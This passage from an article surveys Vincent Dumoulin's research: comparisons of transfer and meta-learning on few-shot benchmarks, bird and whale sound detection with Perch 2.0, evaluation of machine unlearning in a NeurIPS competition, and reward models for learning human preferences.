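Transfer learning and meta-learning had separate benchmarks, so it was hard to know which worked better. In April 2021, a month before the template paper, Dumoulin, as first author, Houlsby and colleagues compared them directly in *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark*. They combined Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a transfer benchmark whose tasks range from recognising pets to estimating distances in street scenes. Each VTAB task comes with 1,000 labelled images. The team removed overlaps between the two collections and called the result VTAB+MD.

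The main transfer method was Big Transfer, which trains a large network on many images and then fine-tunes it for each task. Its opponents included CrossTransformers, which compares images part by part, and SUR, which trains a separate network for each dataset and weights their features to suit the task. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Earlier training data | Meta-Dataset | VTAB |
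|---|---|---|---|
| Big Transfer, large network | 300 million images | 79.4 | 70.6 |
| Big Transfer, small network | ImageNet | 68.0 | 62.9 |
| CrossTransformers | ImageNet | 71.6 | 50.5 |
| SUR | Seven datasets | 71.0 | 42.9 |
| Proto-MAML | Seven datasets | 64.2 | 45.0 |

The large network scored highest on both benchmarks, but it had far more data and capacity than the others. The small network, which is a fairer comparison, scored below CrossTransformers and SUR on Meta-Dataset, so the large network's lead there depended on scale. On VTAB, the small network still outscored both by at least 12 points, which suggests that the meta-learners performed poorly on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

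Proto-MAML, the group's best method of 2019, trailed even the small transfer network on both benchmarks, partly because it took only ten gradient steps per task, and it improved with more. The fine-tuning baseline in the Meta-Dataset paper had also been weaker than necessary. With the same network design, image size and ImageNet training, Big Transfer scored 62.9% on VTAB and the baseline 56.1%. The comparison did not include the universal template. On MSCOCO, which neither method had trained on, the template scored 50.0% and the large transfer network 76.4%, though the template used a much smaller network and far fewer images.

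Scale did not help on every task. The large network scored 76.5% on handwritten characters and 71.3% on sketches, compared with SUR's 92.8% and 81.7%. SUR had trained on other characters and sketches, but CrossTransformers had trained only on ImageNet and still beat the large network on both. More training data seemed to hurt the large network on traffic signs, where it scored 76.2% after training on ImageNet and 69.1% after training on 300 million images, although the margins of error overlap.

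Dumoulin and colleagues then checked what the extra images contributed. Removing every image that also appeared in the tests made almost no difference, but removing all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi, about 3% of the data, cut a mid-sized network's accuracy from 87.1% to 73.1% on aircraft and from 92.5% to 79.2% on birds. A large dataset seems to help mainly because it is likely to contain images related to the new task.

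Meta-learners were also harder to scale up, because an episode's whole support set has to pass through the network together. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images*, published in July 2021, reduced the memory this requires. With larger images, its meta-learner reached 73.9% on Meta-Dataset, compared with 71.5% for a small Big Transfer network. It still trailed that network on VTAB, with 51.4% against 64.3%, so the difficulty of scaling up explained only part of the gap.

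Fine-tuning a whole network for every task takes a lot of computation and storage. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that needs less of both. Linear probing, the least demanding common method, freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features from just before the network's final layer. This works badly when the new task needs details that the later layers have discarded. Head2Toe lets the classifier choose features from every layer. It first trains a classifier on all of them, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, then keeps the most useful features and trains a new classifier on those. The idea is that if fine-tuning changes the network's weights only slightly, its effect on the output is roughly a weighted sum of features already in the network. On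 the VTAB benchmark, Head2Toe averaged 65.8% with one common network, against 63.6% for fine-tuning and 57.0% for linear probing, and needed about 1% of fine-tuning's storage. On photographed house numbers, it reached 84.1%, against 47.5% for linear probing. On a task of locating a simple shape, however, it reached only 64.9%, against 94.8% for fine-tuning.

### Finding birds in field recordings

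Few-shot learning is well suited to animal sounds, because a biologist may have thousands of hours of forest recordings but only a few examples of the call they are looking for. *BIRB* (Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built around this problem. Dumoulin was the fifth of its seven authors.

The training data came from Xeno-Canto, a website where volunteers share recordings of more than 10,000 bird species. Volunteers usually point a microphone at one bird, while recorders left in the field also pick up distant birds, overlapping songs and noise. A BIRB task starts with 1 to 16 clips of a species. The baseline system uses a trained network to compute features for each example clip, averages them, and ranks the clips in an archive by their similarity to that average. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen clip containing the species ranks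 above a randomly chosen clip without it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

Hamer and colleagues left species from the island of Hawai'i out of training. When searching volunteers' recordings for these species, the best network scored 0.93 with 16 examples. On field recordings, it scored 0.77 with 16 examples and 0.66 with one. Two networks trained on general audio did no better than chance on the field recordings.

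Larger networks didn't help here either. A bigger version of the best network scored 0.73 on the same field recordings. The team suspected that most species had too few recordings for a large network to learn from.

Dumoulin later shared first authorship with Otilia Stretcu on *The Search for Squawk* (2025), which describes a method for building such detectors quickly, called agile modelling. According to *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025), a network first computes features for the whole archive and stores them in a database. A search then finds clips that are useful as training examples, and a linear probe learns from them. Because the features never change, each round of labelling and training is fast. The result depends heavily on how good the features are.

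### Perch 2.0

Perch is Google's model that supplies those features. The first version was trained only on birds. *Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) added insects, amphibians and mammals, using about 1.5 million recordings of 14,597 species, although nearly nine in ten recordings were still of birds. Dumoulin was the second of six authors. The core network has 12 million parameters, small enough to run on ordinary computers, and turns five seconds of sound into 1,536 features.

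Its main training task is to name the species. A second task, identifying which of the 1.5 million recordings a clip came from, needs no species labels and pushes the network towards even finer distinctions. In a later phase of training, the species classifier also learns to match the predictions of a second classifier, which compares each clip with learned prototypes of the species.

Many recent models of language and images learn mostly from unlabelled data. Van Merriënboer and colleagues tried several such methods for animal sounds and could not consistently beat training on species labels, possibly because telling similar species apart forces a network to learn detailed features. To test whether detail mattered, they merged the labels of a bird-sound model into broader groups. With 10,906 classes, a linear probe on the model's features averaged 83.7% on the classification tasks of BEANS,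 a benchmark of animal and other sounds. The average fell to 76.1% with 249 classes and 60.8% with 41.

Perch 2.0 set new records on BEANS and on BirdSet, a collection of field recordings of birds. Its ROC-AUC on BirdSet was 0.908, against 0.896 for the best earlier model. Its average precision, another measure of ranking, was 0.431, below the 0.440 of the fine-tuned model BirdMAE-L. On the detection half of BEANS, Perch 2.0 reached its record score of 0.504 only with a prototype-based classifier. With a linear probe, it scored 0.426, below the 0.479 of BioLingual, a model fine-tuned for each task. BioLingual also still scored higher on recordings of mosquitoes.

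### From birds to whales

The training data included almost no marine mammals, only about a dozen recordings of whales and dolphins, mostly made above water with phones. In December 2025, Burns and colleagues tested how well the features worked underwater anyway. Dumoulin was the fourth of six authors. They compared Perch 2.0 with six other models by linear probing, using between 4 and 32 labelled recordings per class and repeating each test five times with different examples. These are ROC-AUC scores with 16 recordings per class. "Seen" means that the model had trained on data from that collection:

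| Task | Perch 2.0 | BirdNET V2.3 | Perch 1.0 | SurfPerch | Google's whale model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer whales, humpbacks and other sounds | 0.977 | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
| Populations of killer whales | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.903 | 0.821 |
| Killer whale or humpback | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.954 |
| Baleen whales and other sounds | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.917 (seen) |
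| Reef sounds | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.986 (seen) | 0.855 |

The remaining two models, AVES-bio and BirdAVES, scored lower than Perch 2.0 on every task. BirdNET, another model trained mainly on birds, beat Perch 2.0 at telling killer whales from humpbacks and tied with it on baleen whales. SurfPerch beat Perch 2.0 on reef sounds, but it had trained on the same collection. With only eight recordings per class, the whale model also scored slightly higher than Perch 2.0 on baleen whales (0.868 to 0.863), again on data it had trained on.

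Perch 2.0's developers trained hundreds of candidate models and chose among them partly by their scores on these same underwater tasks, so its results may be somewhat inflated, and its margins over BirdNET are small. This selection can't explain the strong scores of BirdNET and the first Perch, however, so the broader finding that features learned from birds work on whales looks solid.

The whale model's results are perhaps the best evidence for few-shot learning. Its built-in classifier scored 0.612 at telling killer whales from humpbacks, while a linear probe trained on the same model's features, with 16 examples of each, scored 0.954. Burns and colleagues suspected that the original classifier had adapted too closely to particular microphones or recording conditions. They also suggested reasons why bird models transfer so well, including similarities in how birds and marine mammals produce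 sound, but did not test these explanations.

Other researchers now use Perch 2.0 as a standard starting point. *MetaPerch* (2026) described it as the state of the art and used parts of its design, and the organisers of *BioDCASE* (2026), a competition in choosing which recordings to label, gave every participant the same Perch 2.0 features. A specialised model can still do better in its own domain, as in *Decoding Insect Song* (2026), where a model built for grasshoppers and crickets beat Perch 2.0 on field recordings, both with and without labels from the site.

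## Measuring unlearning and modelling human preferences

Since 2023, Dumoulin has also worked on changing a model after its main training, either to remove the influence of some of its data or to fit it to people's preferences.

### What it means for a model to forget

European data protection law allows people to ask for the removal of a photograph that was used to train a model. Deleting the file isn't enough, because the photograph has already influenced the model's parameters. Retraining the model from scratch without it solves the problem, but doing this for every request takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning instead modifies the existing model to try to remove the photograph's influence.

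Researchers call the examples to remove the forget set and all the others the retain set. The ideal result is a model that could have come from training on the retain set alone. There are many such models, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, therefore compare probabilities. For every set R of possible models, they require

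Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

and the same with the two kinds of model swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, unlearning is exact. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 1.1 times as likely for one kind of model as for the other.

By this definition, a model can forget examples and still classify them correctly. In the competition the paper describes, models retrained without the forget set classified 85.6% of it correctly.

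### The NeurIPS competition

The paper, on which Dumoulin was the seventh of fifteen authors, reports on the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The competition ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. Teams had to modify a network that guesses a person's age group from a photograph of their face. The forget set was about 2% of the training images and included every training photograph of certain people. Teams submitted code without access to the photographs or the model, and the code could run for only about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

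The organisers scored forgetting as follows:

1. They ran a team's code 512 times to get 512 unlearned models, and trained another 512 models without the forget set.
2. For each photograph in the forget set, they recorded every model's confidence in the correct age group.
3. They tried many simple rules for telling the two kinds of model apart from these numbers. One rule might label every model above a certain confidence as unlearned, and another every model between two values. Each rule counts as an attack.
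4. They computed ε from each attack's error rates and kept the largest value, which belongs to the strongest attack.

The formula for the last step is

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) }

Here the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the attack misclassifies as retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it misclassifies as unlearned. Suppose these rates are 0.1 and 0.2, and δ is close to 0. The two terms are ln(0.9 / 0.2) = ln 4.5, about 1.50, and ln(0.8 / 0.1) = ln 8, about 2.08, so ε is the larger, 2.08. Random guessing has error rates of 0.5 and gives ln 1 = 0.

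A photograph with an ε below 0.5 earns one point, and the points halve with each further interval of 0.5, so an ε of 2.08 earns 1/16. The formula in the 2024 paper would double every score, because it numbers the intervals from 0. The paper's text numbers them from 1, as does the organisers' earlier *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), which lists the points for each interval.

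The forgetting score is the average number of points over the forget set. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied it by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one measured on the retain set and the other on new test photographs. For example, a forgetting score of 0.10 with ratios of 95% and 90% gives a final score of 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.086.

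### Did the methods work?

Most of the leading entries damaged the network and then repaired it. One reset the smallest 99% of the weights and then retrained the network on the retain set. It had the best forgetting score but lost the most points for accuracy.

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven leading entries more thoroughly, with 1,024 models of each kind, and compared them with five published methods. Several entries beat the published methods on both forgetting and the final score. The competition's procedure, which used less compute and started every run from the same trained model, had underestimated forgetting in the winning entry.

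They also checked a simpler and very common measure, the accuracy gap, which is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. For instance, plain fine-tuning on the retain set left accuracy on the forget set at 93.6%, 8 points above the retrained models. But several methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores. Two models can have the same average accuracy even if their confidence on individual photographs reveals which one originally trained on them.

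With little or no retuning for a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some entries still beat the published methods and others did not. A published method that trains on random labels for the forget set overtook some entries. A small search found no settings that worked well for the winning entry, while the entry that reset 99% of the weights was by far the best with its original settings.

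The paper gives two reasons for caution. Teams had refined their entries against this score, while the published methods may have had other goals. The researchers partly compensated by tuning the published methods to the same score, though only over a few settings. The other problem is the amount of computation the test needs. Its most careful version used 20 rounds of 1,024 models, so 20,480 models had to be trained with the forget set and as many without it, to find out whether one can avoid retraining a single model. That much training would make sense if one evaluation held for many later requests, but the results on handwritten characters suggest that it often won't.

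In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on five other image datasets and searched much more widely for good settings. The competition's winner was less reliable in these tests, while the second- and fifth-place entries were consistently among the best. Triantafillou and colleagues had left the fifth-place entry out of their analysis because they could not reproduce it.

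Researchers still disagree about how to measure unlearning. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argued that approximate methods need more robust tests because they lack formal guarantees. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025) found pitfalls in tests that try to infer whether an example was in the training data, and called reliable evaluation "an open research question".

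*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the forget set, as the competition's organisers did, but used models that answer questions about images. Of 170 unlearned models that still worked well on the retained data, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy, but 159 had moved further from it in their internal activations. In a separate experiment with reordered answer options, unlearned models correctly answered 25% of the supposedly forgotten questions in one dataset, compared with 6% for the retrained model. The competition's score used only each model's confidence in the right answer, so it could miss such differences.

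### Replacing data that might be withdrawn

*Data Selection for Transfer Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2024) avoided the need to remove anything. Dumoulin was the second of four authors. They considered transfer learning for a new task when the owner of some of the task's images might later forbid training on them but still allow indirect uses, such as checking a model's accuracy.

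For each class, their method finds the ImageNet photographs whose features are most similar on average to the owner's images, relabels them as that class and trains on them instead of the owner's images. If the owner withdraws permission, the model doesn't have to change.

For pets and a collection of everyday objects, this method came close to the accuracy of training on the owner's images. It was clearly less accurate for flowers and one set of satellite images, and did not help for house numbers or another set of aerial images. It worked better the more the new task resembled ImageNet.

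Sepahvand and colleagues call the method exact, but only under a relaxed definition that allows the withdrawn images to influence which replacements the method selects. They say the definition isn't meant for privacy.

### How a reward model learns

Developers of language models also adjust them after training to produce answers that people prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

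Pr[annotator picks A over B] = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 73%. If the annotator picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin (the first author), Johnson and three colleagues interpreted the same procedure as fitting a generative model. Suppose an annotator has a probability distribution p* over answers, with more probability on those they like, and picks A over B with probability p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)). This rule, which psychologists call the Luce choice rule, has the same form as the reward model's prediction, so with enough comparisons e^r becomes proportional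 to p*. If p* is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the annotator picks A 75% of the time, and the scores end up ln 3, or about 1.1, apart. A language model can also learn p* directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

This only works if the assumption about how people choose is right, and for text the Luce rule tends to favour short sentences. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer sentences usually have much lower probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator with a model trained only on long sentences. Under the uncorrected rule, this annotator preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, compared with 5% after a correction for length.

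### Two annotators and a lukewarm coffee

A more serious problem, which Dumoulin and colleagues call annotator misspecification, arises when a model assumes a single annotator but the data come from several who disagree. In their example, two people compare coffees of random temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, but the data don't record who made each choice. The model learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

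A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Temperature runs from −10 to 10, and one person's ideal is an iced coffee at −2.5, while the other's is a hot coffee at 2.5. Both judge equally often and always pick the coffee closer to their ideal. The ideal iced coffee beats every other coffee when the first person judges and half of them when the second does, so it wins 75% of its comparisons. By symmetry, so does the ideal hot coffee. A lukewarm coffee at 0 also wins 75%, whoever is judging. Because all three have the same record, a single score per coffee cannot distinguish the two favourites from the lukewarm one.

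The same thing happened with text. When one simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the trained model often wrote sentences of medium length. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same technique failed on sentences. All of these annotators were simulated, so the experiments show that the problem can occur but not how common it is in real data.

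*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also treats preference learning as estimating a distribution. It reports that its method represents human beliefs better than recent methods based on normalising flows, another family of generative models.

### Fitting a reward model to one person

In the next paper, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) kept track of who had made each choice. They began with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people every time, while one that chooses at random in those proportions disappoints everyone about half the time. To do better, a model has to know who it is answering. Dumoulin was the second of nine authors.

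Their reward model computes a list of features φ for each answer, which are the same for everyone, and multiplies them by a personal list of weights w:

reward for person h = φ(answer) · w_h

Suppose answer A has features (3, 1) and answer B has (1, 2). A person with weights (1, 0.5) gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2. A person with weights (−1, 1) gives A a reward of −2 and B a reward of 1, so they prefer B. During training, the model learns the features and each person's weights from many people's choices. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights from a few comparisons. This is much like the linear probes that Dumoulin and others used to find bird calls from a few examples.

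Barreto and colleagues also worked out how best to collect the training data. With m people who each judge n pairs, the main term in their bound on the error grows with

√( (W / n + B) / m )

where W measures how much the model's loss varies within one person's judgements and B how much its average varies between people. More judgements per person reduce only the W term. If W and B are both 1 and there is money for 1,000 judgements, asking 1,000 people for one each gives about 0.045, while asking ten people for 100 each gives about 0.32. It is therefore better to ask many people a little than a few people a lot.

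To test the model, they simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had no access to these properties and had to learn its own features from the users' choices. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time, averaged over 500 users. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models of 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Adapting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help either, which suggests that the model has to learn the features through training that distinguishes between people.

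The model had little advantage on a different test, which used the same people for training and testing. It scored 61.61%, while the developers of an earlier personalised method had reported 61.49% for theirs. Two other research groups proposed the same design at about the same time.

Barreto and colleagues did not test personalisation on real individuals. As a closer approximation, they used existing reward models as the users, eight for one dataset and ten for another, because each reflects the average preferences of a group of real people. They kept only the examples on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons from a new "user", their method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. They expect a larger advantage with real individuals, since averaging hides some of the disagreement between people.
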